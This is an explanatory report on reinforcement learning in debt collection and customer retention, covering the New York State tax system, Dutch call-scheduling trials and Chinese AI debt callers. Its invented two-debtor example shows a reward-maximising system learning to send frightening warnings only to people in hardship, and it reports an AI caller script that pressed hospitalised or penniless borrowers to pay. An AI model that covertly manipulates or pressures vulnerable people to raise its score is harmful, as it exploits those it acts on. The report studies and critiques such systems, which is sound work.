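# Reinforcement learning in debt collection and customer retention: limits on systems that act on vulnerable people

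## What these systems optimize and whom they act on

Collections is the work of getting overdue debts paid, as when a phone company calls a customer who is two months behind on the bill. Retention is the work of keeping customers subscribed, playing or talking. A common example is a streaming service offering a half-price month to someone who has just clicked "cancel". Both jobs require many small decisions about whom to contact, when, and what to say. Companies and governments now hand some of those decisions to software that learns from the results.

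A reinforcement learning system tries actions, gets feedback, and over time shifts toward the actions that raise a score. In debt collection and customer retention, the score goes up when a person pays or stays. That goal is legitimate in itself, since creditors have lawful claims and someone in arrears often does better with a workable payment plan than with silence and mounting charges. But many of the people who receive these messages are short of money, ill, lonely, addicted or unsure of their rights, and the message that is most effective at getting them to pay or stay may also harm them most. The question is therefore what limits to place on the software.

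### Rewards, policies and planning ahead

The score is called the reward. For a lender, it might be the number of pounds received within thirty days of a letter. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A manager could write a simple policy by hand, such as "Text anyone a week late, ring anyone a month late". A trained policy has the same form but covers far more situations. *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making* (2021) used five years of government debt collection data to recommend among ten actions for each debtor, within the agency's own rules. A pilot then applied the actions whose estimated reward exceeded 0.5, for "faster, less costly and more debt collection".

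The simplest learner of this type is a bandit. Suppose a lender has three subject lines for a reminder email. A bandit mostly sends the one that has brought in the most payments so far, and occasionally tries the others in case the early results were luck. Its choice may depend on who is receiving the email, but not on how the email will affect what happens the following month.

For that one needs a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which each action yields a reward and also changes the situation the next decision faces. Think of a credit card account that stays overdue from March to June. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formal parts:

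- a set of states (what the account looks like this month: balance, missed payments, last contact);
- a set of actions (ring, text, offer a plan, wait);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of each state next month given this month's state and action;
- a reward $R(s, a, s')$, here the month's payment.

A harsh call in March may bring in £30 but lead the customer to stop answering the phone in April. The model represents that second effect in its transition probabilities. It also assumes that the state carries the significant details of the past, a condition described in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A lender's file rarely meets this condition, because it shows payments and calls but usually leaves out rent arrears, depression and debts to other creditors. Researchers call this a partially observable problem.

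What the system maximizes is the expected discounted sum of rewards. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the goal in the usual way: find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts.

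In this invented example, a higher discount factor, which gives later payments more weight, leads the system to choose the gentler action. A stern demand brings in £30 today and nothing afterwards, while a payment plan brings in nothing today but £20 in each of the next three months. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan is worth 18 + 16.20 + 14.58 = £48.78, so the system offers it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the plan is worth £17.50, less than the £30 from the demand, so the system sends the demand.

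A reinforcement learning system can plan beyond the immediate reward. The return has a recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so the value of an action is what it earns now plus the discounted value of the condition it leaves the person in. For example, a games company might give a player a bonus that costs £2 tonight and makes the player likelier to open the app every night from then on. A learner that optimizes only tonight's reward drops the bonus, while one that plans ahead keeps it as an investment in the player's habits.

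Real systems already optimize for long-term goals like these. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) cites two earlier examples, New York State's tax collection system and an advertising system whose policy took into account how each ad affected a customer's lifetime value. Pinterest engineers based rewards on what users do after a recommendation, including how deeply they engage in the session and whether they take up new uses of the site. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), randomized online tests showed consistent gains in engagement and retention measures, and the company has deployed the method in several parts of its service. Users may keep coming back because they like the site or for other reasons, and the retention measure rises in either case.

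*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that platforms have considered moving to long-term metrics partly to get rid of clickbait, which is a short-term trick. But a longer horizon also gives a recommender the many steps it needs to get someone addicted.

### Who is vulnerable, and what money worries do

A vulnerable person is someone whose circumstances make harm from the other party's conduct more likely. That is close to the definition used by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in Britain. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) lists four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as new caring duties, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as weak literacy or numeracy. The regulator treats vulnerability as "a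 spectrum of risk" on which anyone can move. It also covers a lot of people. In the FCA's 2024 survey of nearly 18,000 adults, 49% showed at least one such characteristic, as Roberts reported in *FCA: 49% of UK adults financially vulnerable*, down from 52% in 2022. A category that takes in half the country is too broad to serve as a switch in software, and most people in it will never come to harm from a reminder letter. (Courts and legislators have drawn narrower lines.)

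Poor mental health and trouble with debt tend to go together. Andelic and Feeney (2022), in *Poor mental health is associated with the exacerbation of personal debt problems*, followed 86 people who had received advice about a formal debt settlement. Those who had not completed the application ten weeks later had significantly poorer mental health than those who had. The sample was small and the association doesn't show which way the causation runs, but it suggests that the people who most need a settlement may be the ones who don't complete the application.

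A bolder claim is that shortage of money itself impairs thinking. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study by Mani and colleagues, which found that Indian sugarcane farmers scored lower on reasoning tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. The gap was comparable to the effect of losing a night's sleep. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 experiments and quasi-experiments with 30,341 participants and found a much smaller average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, with evidence too weak to settle whether any effect exists. Studies that gave people cash provided moderate evidence for an effect, while studies that compared people before and after payday provided moderate evidence against one. Neither result held up reliably when the researchers varied their analysis.

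Some individual experiments are still hard to dismiss. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?* (2025), Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues paid some low-income piece-rate workers in India earlier than others. Those paid earlier immediately paid off debts and bought household essentials, and then produced 7% more, with fewer costly mistakes. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026), Zhu, You and colleagues asked villagers in two Chinese provinces to imagine a sudden bill, either large or small. In Yunnan, those who imagined the large bill averaged 54.6% on a reasoning test, against 61.5% for the others. In Shaanxi, where incomes were less than half as high, the size of the bill made no difference to scores. Patience about money did not change significantly in either province.

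Laboratory work on the "scarcity mindset" has fared worse. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 published studies with larger samples and got a significant result in four. *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023) objects to the choice of studies. But three of the four successful replications reminded people of a financial constraint and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision, which is roughly what a collection letter does.

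The most useful result for debt collection comes from a reanalysis of a 2012 experiment on scarcity. The experiment gave some players of a shooting game few shots ("poor") and others many ("rich"), and let some of them borrow more at 100% interest. The poor borrowed a larger share of their budgets and did worse as a result, and the original researchers concluded that scarcity had made them neglect the cost. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) counted how often each group faced the choice. The poor ran out of shots and could borrow on 45% of levels, the rich on 2%. When they could borrow, the poor did so 69% of the time and the rich every time. In a new version of the game that offered both groups insurance equally often, the poor bought fewer bad-value policies than the rich.

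Some debtors may be thinking less well than usual, but the evidence is mixed, so the case for limits should not rest on that claim. It is much clearer that people with no savings face worse options, and face them more often. Someone who takes out an expensive loan to meet the demand in an alarming letter may have reasoned well about a bad set of choices.

### Persuasion, dark patterns and manipulation

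A lender can try to change what a borrower does by truthfully offering to waive a £12 late fee for payment by Friday, or by hinting at bailiffs it has no intention of sending. Carroll and colleagues separate such cases by what the person knows and accepts. Influence is persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't assent. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, often without the person noticing. It doesn't require a lie. In their example, a speaker who wants to keep a friend off a plane talks about real recent crashes.

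A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, by obstruction, pressure or concealment. The standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. Designers generally create dark patterns by hand to target a particular weakness. Carroll and colleagues worry that a learning system could come to steer people in the same ways without any designer intending it. They describe this kind of manipulation along four dimensions.

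A system has an **incentive** for a behavior if the behavior raises its reward during training. The formal test is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person's beliefs, moods or habits. The system may not learn to use such a path if it has too little data or training.

A system has **intent**, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects its objective, whether or not it is conscious. This criterion separates accidents, such as one frightening text sent while the system is trying things out, from patterns, such as frightening texts reliably sent to the same sort of person. Intent is hard to establish when nobody can tell how the model represents the world, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible in any case. *Manipulation and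 the AI Act* (2025) lists ways around the difficulty: inferring intention from the designers, from the product's purpose, or, much as negligence law does, from the foreseeable effect.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept it as a good proxy for manipulation but warn against tying the two together too closely. A lender could say in every message that software chose the wording, which would make the system less covert, but the wording might work just as well.

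Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action is harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. People disagree about how what happened compares with what would have happened otherwise. Small harms also add up, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of years lost to mindless scrolling.

A workable limit on these systems has to use harm to separate bad influence from the rest. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation, which roughly amounts to forbidding it. Carroll and colleagues reply with the example of software that chooses the order of a student's math exercises. Its whole purpose is to change what the student believes, and the student may have asked for that. A payment reminder is also useful because it changes what the recipient believes.

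### Two debtors and three limits

Suppose a lender can respond to an overdue account by offering a payment plan or sending an urgent warning. The figures that follow are invented.

| Debtor | Pays if offered a plan | Pays if sent a warning | What the warning costs the debtor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has savings | £60 | £55 | £0 |
| In hardship | £20 | £45 | £50 |

The £50 is new borrowing and missed rent. A system trained to maximize payments would offer the debtor with savings a plan, which brings in £60 rather than the £55 from a warning. It would send the debtor in hardship the warning, which brings in £45 rather than the £20 from a plan. The warnings therefore go only to people in hardship, because only they pay more when frightened than when offered a plan. Nobody asked for this, and the system's reward doesn't measure hardship.

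If 20 of 1,000 debtors (2%) are in hardship, the system collects £59,700. Offering everybody a plan would have collected £59,200. The warnings earn the lender an extra £500, less than 1% of the total, and cost the 20 people in hardship £1,000.

The system can select a warning without certainty that the person is in hardship. If the probability of hardship is $p$, a plan brings in $60 - 40p$ on average and a warning $55 - 10p$, so the warning brings in more once $p$ exceeds one in six. A few missed payments and a declined card might be enough to put the probability above that threshold.

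Whether this is manipulation depends on incentive, intent, harm and covertness. The incentive is £25 per debtor, and the harm is £50. The pattern is systematic, which is most of what intent means here. Covertness is arguable, because the debtor can see the warning but can't see that signs of hardship prompted it. Someone who read only the letter might find nothing wrong with it.

Carroll and colleagues mention two ways to remove a bad incentive, restricting what the system can do and penalizing the influence. The first restriction to try is an action mask, a hard rule that removes an action from the system's choices in a given situation. Here the rule would be "no urgent warnings to anyone in hardship". It is easy to audit because the log shows any warning sent to a flagged account. But it works only if somebody has recorded the hardship. The FCA tells firms to help customers disclose their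 needs and to keep a note of them, yet many customers stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of different treatment, according to Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers*. If the lender has flagged 10 of the 20, the other 10 can still get the warning, because the system works from missed payments, not the flag. The lender also earns £25 more from each person it fails to flag, which gives it a financial reason not to record hardship.

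A penalty subtracts an amount from the reward in proportion to harm. With weight $w$, the warning to the debtor in hardship is worth $45 - 50w$, and the plan is still worth £20. The choice changes once

$$45 - 50w < 20, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > 0.5.$$

A lender that counts each pound of harm as 40p keeps sending warnings, since 45 − 20 = 25, while one that counts it as a full pound stops. The £50 of harm never appears in the lender's accounts, so someone has to estimate it. If the estimate is £25, the lender stops only if it counts each pound of harm as more than a pound.

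An average-cost limit caps expected harm across everyone the system acts on. Suppose the cap is £1 per debtor and a lender has 1,000 debtors, of whom 20 (2%) are in hardship and each lose £50 if they get the warning. The average harm is 0.02 × £50 = £1, so the system meets the limit while still warning all 20. If 4% were in hardship, warning them all would raise the average to £2, so the system could warn only half of them, but the cap doesn't determine which half. The limit also becomes easier to meet as the lender adds customers who aren't in hardship. With another 1,000 customers who have savings, the average falls to 50p, though the same 20 people still miss their rent.

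## New York State's tax collection system

In December 2009, New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance began using IBM software to recommend the next step for each overdue tax bill. This is an early documented use of reinforcement learning on real debtors. The system's builders described the method in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010). They reported the first year's results in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) and concluded that "all parties win".

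The department collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes, from family businesses and Fortune 500 companies alike. Under the old procedure, every case in its call center followed the same steps. An agent phoned the debtor, and if that didn't settle the debt, the department issued a warrant and then took money from the debtor's bank account or wages. Someone who had fallen behind once after years of paying on time got the same treatment as a chronic delinquent. Miller and colleagues reasonably call this inefficient and unfair.

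A New York tax warrant is a public filing, unrelated to arrest, that gives the state the rights of a creditor who has won a court judgment, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Report On Proposed Changes To New York State Statute Of Limitations* (2010). It lasts 20 years, and any payment restarts the 20 years, even money the state has taken without the debtor's consent. With a warrant, the department can garnish wages or impose a levy, which orders a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money. Much of a warrant's value to the department comes from these later steps. A learning system that counted only immediate payments would miss that value, so IBM modeled collections as a Markov decision process.

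### From taxpayer records to recommended actions

The system uses about 200 features of each taxpayer, such as the total balance, tax paid last year, payments since the department's last action and the number of bankruptcy filings. The department kept profiles of more than 2 million taxpayers. IBM typically trained the system on roughly 200,000 of them, with five to ten snapshots of each, about a million records in all. The reward was dollars collected, though Miller and colleagues say it could also reflect other measures of compliance.

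Two hundred features produce too many combinations to estimate the value of every action for each combination. The software therefore sorts taxpayers into segments in which each action has a roughly uniform effect. IBM set the first splits by hand, based on where the case was and whether it had a warrant, and the software found the rest. Within each segment $x$, a linear regression assigns a coefficient $R(x,a)$ to each action $a$, which is the estimated long-term return from using that action on one more taxpayer.

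A linear program, a standard method for dividing up limited resources, then decides how many taxpayers in each segment get each action. It picks the numbers $M(x,a)$ that maximize

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{a} R(x,a)\,M(x,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{a} C(x,a)\,M(x,a) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{a} M(x,a) = N_x .$$

$C(x,a)$ is the staff time an action takes, $B$ is the time available and $N_x$ is the number of taxpayers in segment $x$. Doing nothing counts as an action, so each taxpayer gets exactly one. In practice, each office had its own budget of hours, and the department capped the number of times the system could use each action.

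The software then repeats the regression and the linear program, looking further ahead each time. The usual rule for looking ahead is the Bellman equation, which sets the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The trouble is that the department may not have the staff, or the legal right, to take the best action next time. Abe and colleagues replaced the maximum with the action the department would actually take under its limits:

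$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\pi^*(s')\big)\right], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\right].$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies that stay within the limits, and the second average is taken over all taxpayers. As an invented example, suppose a warrant is valuable only because a later levy would bring in $1,000. If staff have time to levy only half the accounts with warrants, the warrant's value is about $500 under the constrained equation. Under the ordinary equation it would be about $1,000, and the system would issue warrants that staff had no time to follow up.

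To simplify this version, Abe and colleagues also assume that the overall mix of debtors stays about the same whatever the department does, even though individual debtors' situations change. The software can then check the limits against the current population instead of having to forecast a future one.

Reviews of a case don't come at regular intervals, so the deployed algorithm compares actions by their advantage,

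$$A(s,a) = \frac{1}{\Delta t_s}\left(Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right),$$

where $\Delta t_s$ is the time until the next recorded state. If a call is worth $560, a letter $500 and the next review is two weeks away, the call has an advantage of zero and the letter has one of −$30 a week. Subtracting the best value removes most of the difference between large and small debts, leaving the regression to learn which action works better. In the constrained version, the action that the linear program allocates again takes the place of the best one.

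Abe and colleagues also tested the method on records of charity mailings and of marketing by the department store Saks Fifth Avenue, using invented resource limits. In later rounds, policies learned with the limits built in did better than policies learned without them and limited only at the end. On the charity data, the final gap was about 4% of what the original mailing policy had earned.

### Limits on hours and limits on actions

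The following actions were available for cases in the call center and elsewhere, except field visits, which only district offices could make. The department estimated the times from past records.

| Action | Staff time | Most per day |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 36 seconds | 5,000 |
| Phone call | 8.4 minutes | 2,000 |
| Warrant | 36 seconds | 5,000 |
| Levy | 5.4 minutes | 5,000 |
| Wage garnishment | 36 seconds | 10 |
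| Field visit | 37.5 minutes | 5,000 |
| No action | none | 100,000 |

The system could also move a case from the call center to a district office or a specialist team. It had two of the three kinds of limit, action masks and an average-cost limit, but no penalty for harm to debtors.

The average-cost limit covered staff time. An hour is enough for about seven phone calls or a hundred warrants. Suppose a call brings in $100 on average and a warrant $50 (these figures are also invented). Calls then bring in more per debtor, but warrants bring in $5,000 per hour of staff time and calls about $700. When hours are short, the linear program therefore issues warrants first. A warrant can damage a debtor's credit for years, but the calculation includes only the 36 seconds of staff time it takes. The daily cap limits how many warrants are issued, though it doesn't depend on who receives them.

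The masks came from about 300 business and legal rules that department staff had written. Before each allocation, a separate program applied the rules to every taxpayer's record and marked each action as allowed or forbidden. Abe and colleagues print four of the rules.

One rule forbids letters to anyone "whose mailing address is invalid". This saves postage but does little for the debtor, who may not know about the debt, and none of the four printed rules prevents the department from issuing a warrant in the meantime. Another rule allows contact only about an assessment that is open and mature, which keeps the department from chasing people too early. A third forbids letters to someone with an active promise to pay within 30 days, which gives the debtor some relief from mail and avoids disturbing an arrangement that may be working.

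The fourth rule has the most legal weight. It forbids a levy "unless the taxpayer has at least one perfected warrant", meaning one the state has properly filed. This protects people from having money taken without a formal step first. However, masking one action can raise the value the system assigns to another harsh action. Here, a warrant makes a later levy possible, so the constrained Bellman equation includes the money that follows in the warrant's value.

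None of the four rules depends on whether the debtor can afford to pay, though some of the other 296 or so may. According to the Bar Association, New York law protected debtors in other ways. Garnishment could not take more than 10% of a person's earnings or reduce take-home pay below $217.50 a week, and the state could not take Social Security, public assistance or unemployment benefits. But the earnings limits didn't cover self-employed people, whose receipts the department commonly levied without limit. If a levy hit a bank account that held protected benefits, an owner who knew about the exemption could claim it.

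### Reading segment 212

The finished policy is a list of segments, each with its conditions and a count of actions, so a person can read it. Segment 212 contains taxpayers who meet these conditions, among others:

- the case is in the call center and has no warrant;
- the taxpayer paid less than a set amount of tax last year (the published version hides the figure);
- the taxpayer has at least one "non-restricted" financial source, which a levy requires;
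- the taxpayer's sales tax status is inactive;
- no payment has arrived since the department's last action.

The system recommended warrants for 5,103 of these people and no action for the other 152. Abe and colleagues take the financial source as a sign that planning ahead works properly, because the system recommends warrants where levies could follow.

An inactive sales tax record and a small tax payment fit a trader who is hiding income, but they also fit someone whose shop has failed and who is living on what is left in the bank. The Bar Association's report gives examples of such debtors from before the system went live. One was a self-employed mechanic who earned less than $10,000 a year. The department was pursuing him for more than $200,000 in sales taxes from 1982, when he co-owned a failing gas station. Another was a blind former newsstand vendor who hadn't filed a final return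 when she closed her stand in 1986. The published conditions would not distinguish people like these from evaders, so they aren't enough to establish whether the system exploits vulnerable people.

Taxpayers in segment 341 had paid more than a set amount of tax the year before, were still active for sales tax, owed relatively large sums and had money the state could collect. The system recommended moving 201 of them to district offices and taking no action on the other 1,424. Abe and colleagues attribute the split to limited resources. Because agents' time was scarce, most of the segment got no action, while 97% of segment 212 got a warrant, which took 36 seconds.

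### The first year's results

Before launch, IBM could test the policy only on records of what agents had done under the old one. Its method was to give more weight to past cases in which agents happened to do what the new policy would do more often:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,R(s,a)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. If agents had issued warrants to 20% of a segment and the new policy would issue them to 60%, each past warrant counts three times. By this measure the new policy did considerably better. The weakness is that IBM had to estimate $\pi$ from the records. An agent who had just spoken to a debtor might have known that a warrant would work, and the method would then credit the warrant with the agent's judgment.

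Expectations at launch were fairly modest. In Route Fifty's *NY turns $10 million investment into $1 billion in savings* (2010), a department official put the expected gain at $100 million over three years. (The billion in the headline came from an older audit system.) Miller and colleagues then compared 2010, the first full year, with 2009:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Revenue from overdue taxes | up $83 million (8%) |
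| Warrants issued | down 9% |
| Revenue per warrant | up 22% |
| Levies served | down 3% |
| Revenue per levy | up 11% |

Collections usually grew by 2 to 4% a year, so they credit the system with $40 to $50 million of the increase. In a short summary also titled *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) call the result "a win for all" and add that 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced warrants or levies.

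The 9% fall in warrants is the best evidence that debtors gained. It may also explain part of the 22% rise in revenue per warrant. If the department had dropped only warrants that brought in nothing, the average would have risen by about 10%, with no loss to the state and real relief for the people spared. But if both figures cover the same warrants, total warrant revenue also rose by about 11%, and that extra money came from debtors.

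### Did all parties gain?

The comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the system's effect from those of other changes in 2010. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the other changes should have hurt collections. In 2009, the state had begun requiring banks to match their customers against its list of tax debtors, which produced many new accounts to levy, and the department expected that effect to fade. The economy was weak, and the call center was short of staff until October 2010. The department had forecast growth of only 3%.

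Miller and colleagues' list leaves out a discount the state offered from January 15 to March 15, 2010, which reduced penalties and interest for people who paid off old tax debts (Flanagan, 2010, *Senator Flanagan Making Residents Aware Of State Tax Program*). The state cut these charges by 80% on bills more than six years old and by 50% on bills between three and six years old, and nearly 800,000 taxpayers may have been eligible, according to QNS's *State gives break to get PAID* (2010). The offer began about six weeks after the system went live. It probably brought in money that year, and if the department credited those payments to warrants already on file, it also raised revenue per warrant. Miller and colleagues don't say whether the $83 million includes payments made under the offer.

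Growth had also jumped in 2009, when collections rose 6% without the new system. The department had expected a rise because of bank matching, though levies accounted for only about a third of it. One more good year is weak evidence for any particular cause. The change in the number of warrants is harder to attribute to other causes, because the system recommended fewer warrants while the department had long assumed that more warrants meant more money.

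The department could have run a better test by picking some call-center cases at random and handling them under the old rules for six months. IBM had built a way to run two models side by side until one proved better, and the old rules could have been one of the two. The published accounts include no results from this feature. Nearly all their authors worked for IBM, which planned to sell the system, or for the department, which had paid about $4 million for it. These authors chose what to count, though their counts of warrants and dollars may be accurate.

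The results do not measure hardship or describe the people who still received a warrant or a levy, who have to be included in "all parties." The additional revenue may have come from people who could easily pay and had been ignoring the bill, or from people who then missed their rent. Either is possible even though fewer warrants were issued overall. The department already recorded each taxpayer's bankruptcy filings, so it could at least have compared bankruptcies after a levy in 2009 and in 2010. It could also have reported how many people asked for a payment plan or claimed that a levy had taken protected benefits.

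The state probably gained, though by an unknown amount, and many debtors avoided a serious and often pointless step. No evidence supports the claim that everybody gained.

### What became of the system

No independent evaluation seems to have followed, and it is unclear whether the system still runs. Civil enforcement tax collections rose from $1.6 billion in the 2019–20 fiscal year to $2.0 billion in 2024–25, according to the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance's *Department operations*, but those totals don't isolate the effect of any software.

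The best clue is an interview in *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (Williams, 2024) with Argi O'Leary, a former head of the department's civil enforcement division who left in 2021. She said that the department used "automated business rules" to collect overdue taxes and that she knew of no AI processes there. The department may have retired the learning system by then. But the IBM software produced its policy as rules that a standard rules program could carry out, so an official could truthfully describe such a system as automated business rules.

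New York has since required agencies to publish a yearly list of their automated decision-making tools, with each tool's purpose and the date its use began, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 502*. The New York State Senate's *Section 501 Definitions* (2025) covers software that uses algorithms to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making", which seems to include a program that recommends warrants.

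In a separate state inventory, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any AI that directly affects the public, for a total of 19 programs, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The inventory left out "back-office or purely internal" tools, and an agency might well classify software that advises its own collectors as one of these. The next edition is due on December 30, 2026.

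Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* also requires agencies to assess the impact of their tools and to stop using any tool that an assessment finds to be discriminatory or biased. A test for bias alone would not catch a collections policy that treated every group alike but took money people needed for rent.

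## Field experiments with algorithmic and AI debt callers

New York's tax department had no control group, so nobody can say how much of its extra revenue came from the new system. Two private companies ran better tests by assigning some debtors at random, so a difference in repayment between the groups reflects the treatment rather than the kind of debtor in each. A collection agency in the Netherlands let an algorithm decide whom its staff should phone, and a consumer lender in China had software make the calls.

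### Choosing whom to call in the Netherlands

In June 2020, the Dutch agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided when to call 3,885 of them, and an algorithm decided when to call the other 3,954. The same people made the calls in both groups, so the trial tested only the decision to call. The agency designed and ran the trial itself, ending it in January 2021 (Zhou, 2024, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*). Zhou and Qingchen Wang analyzed the results and found that the algorithm obtained higher repayment rates with fewer calls.

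An earlier, separate Dutch trial gives an idea of how such an algorithm works and how large the gains can be. It concerned customers of one insurance company, and van de Geer, Wang and Bhulai (2018), in *Where's my money?*, describe its method. They modeled collections as a Markov decision process, as IBM had in New York. From past cases they estimated the chance $\hat{p}$ that a debtor in a given state would settle in full before the agency took legal action. The state $x_i$ of debtor $i$ included the sum owed, the days since the case arrived and the calls made so far. The value of phoning someone today is the change that one more call makes to that estimate:

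$$\Delta_i = \hat{p}(x_i \text{ with one more call}) - \hat{p}(x_i).$$

Wang explains in *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* that the agency could make only a limited number of calls each day, so it phoned the people for whom a call had the highest value. In a made-up example, it would phone a debtor whose chance of paying would rise from 40% to 50% with a call before one whose chance would rise from 95% to 96%.

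The trial covered 921 debtors who arrived in January and February 2018. The old fixed rules handled 466 of them and the algorithm 455. The average recovery rate was 65% under the algorithm, with 1,064 calls, and 57% under the old rules, with 1,355 calls. The difference in the share of debtors who settled in full was smaller, 62.6% under the algorithm and 59.0% under the old rules, and could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

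The algorithm gave more calls to debtors who had been in collections longer, had not had a call recently, had picked up the phone before or had contacted the agency themselves. The last two criteria are a little awkward because they direct more calls to people who cooperate, such as someone who rings the agency to explain a problem. The inputs that van de Geer and colleagues list do not include income or health, so the algorithm could not directly distinguish a forgetful customer from a struggling one.

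They planned to add the comments that collectors write about each case, and the 2020 algorithm used such notes. Zhou and Wang found that the notes helped to predict who would repay and gave clues about what motivated borrowers or kept them from paying. Boltz (2024), a bankruptcy lawyer writing in *Law Review (Economics)* about their paper, highlights the finding that talk about the consequences of not paying had little impact on repayment. This finding may understate the effect of such talk, because collectors may save it for the people they least expect to pay. If it holds, though, an agency could forbid most threats and lose little money.

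The notes may also record hardship that nobody has flagged, such as a lost job. Software that reads the notes to rank calls could also find people who need a payment plan or a pause. The agency would have to ask for that separately, since better repayment forecasts don't by themselves lead to gentler treatment.

Fewer calls are themselves a benefit to debtors, and people who settle early avoid a legal procedure. But the registry entry for the 2020 trial lists repayment as the only outcome, and the 2018 results cover only repayment, speed and calls. Neither set of outcomes measures whether people paid by borrowing elsewhere or falling behind on rent.

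Wang may also have a commercial interest in the subject. According to the University of Amsterdam's *the dutch are good with optimisation issues* (2020), he wrote his doctoral thesis partly on debt recovery and then joined the University of Hong Kong. In an interview with the investor Connect Ventures, a founder of an AI collections company names "Qingchen", a professor of machine learning at that university, as a co-founder.

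### A scripted voice in China

The Dutch borrowers always spoke to a person. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when AI makes the calls. They used a Chinese online lender's records of more than 22 million overdue cases from April 2021 to December 2023. The lender has about 10 million active users, most of them under 30, who mostly pay 24% interest a year. It starts phoning borrowers on the second day after a missed payment.

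The lender had introduced its AI callers in 2018. They spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognize as a machine's. The software transcribed what the borrower said, sorted it into one of seven categories and answered from a script. It gave the amount overdue, asked for payment within two hours and warned of late fees and a damaged credit record. In the sample script, if a borrower had no money, the AI caller replied, "You can always find a way to raise money", and suggested asking family and friends. If the borrower was in the hospital, it offered sympathy but still asked for the payment.

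Choi and colleagues compared these callers with human ones in two ways. The first relies on the lender's rule for repeat late payers. If the remaining principal was 300 yuan (about $42) or less, the case nearly always stayed with the AI. Above that, a person took over by day 6. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff measures the effect of the caller. This is called a regression discontinuity design. Borrowers' age, sex, education, credit score and overdue amount showed no significant jump at the cutoff, which supports the comparison. The contrast between the two groups is weaker in the first few days, because the AI also handled about 80% of the cases just above 300 yuan on days 2 and 3.

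The second comparison is a randomized trial with 147,424 cases. Each month, the lender drew 10% of the larger debts of borrowers who were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of these debts from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over after that. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

The measure in both comparisons is the money repaid by day $T$, discounted at 24% a year and divided by the amount $D$ that was overdue on day 2:

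$$\text{share repaid}_T = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{c_t}{(1+0.24/365)^{\,t-2}},$$

where $c_t$ is the payment on day $t$. Because payments include late fees, the share can exceed 100%.

| Days overdue | Just under 300 yuan: AI | Just over 300 yuan: human by day 6 | Trial: AI, then human from day 6 | Trial: always human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
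| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 90 | 80.0% | 86.4% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

On small debts, the AI was 9 percentage points behind human callers after a month and about 5 points behind after a year. In the trial, it was 12 points behind by day 5. Human callers then made up most of the difference within days, but a year later, borrowers who had started with four days of AI calls had still repaid 0.7 points less.

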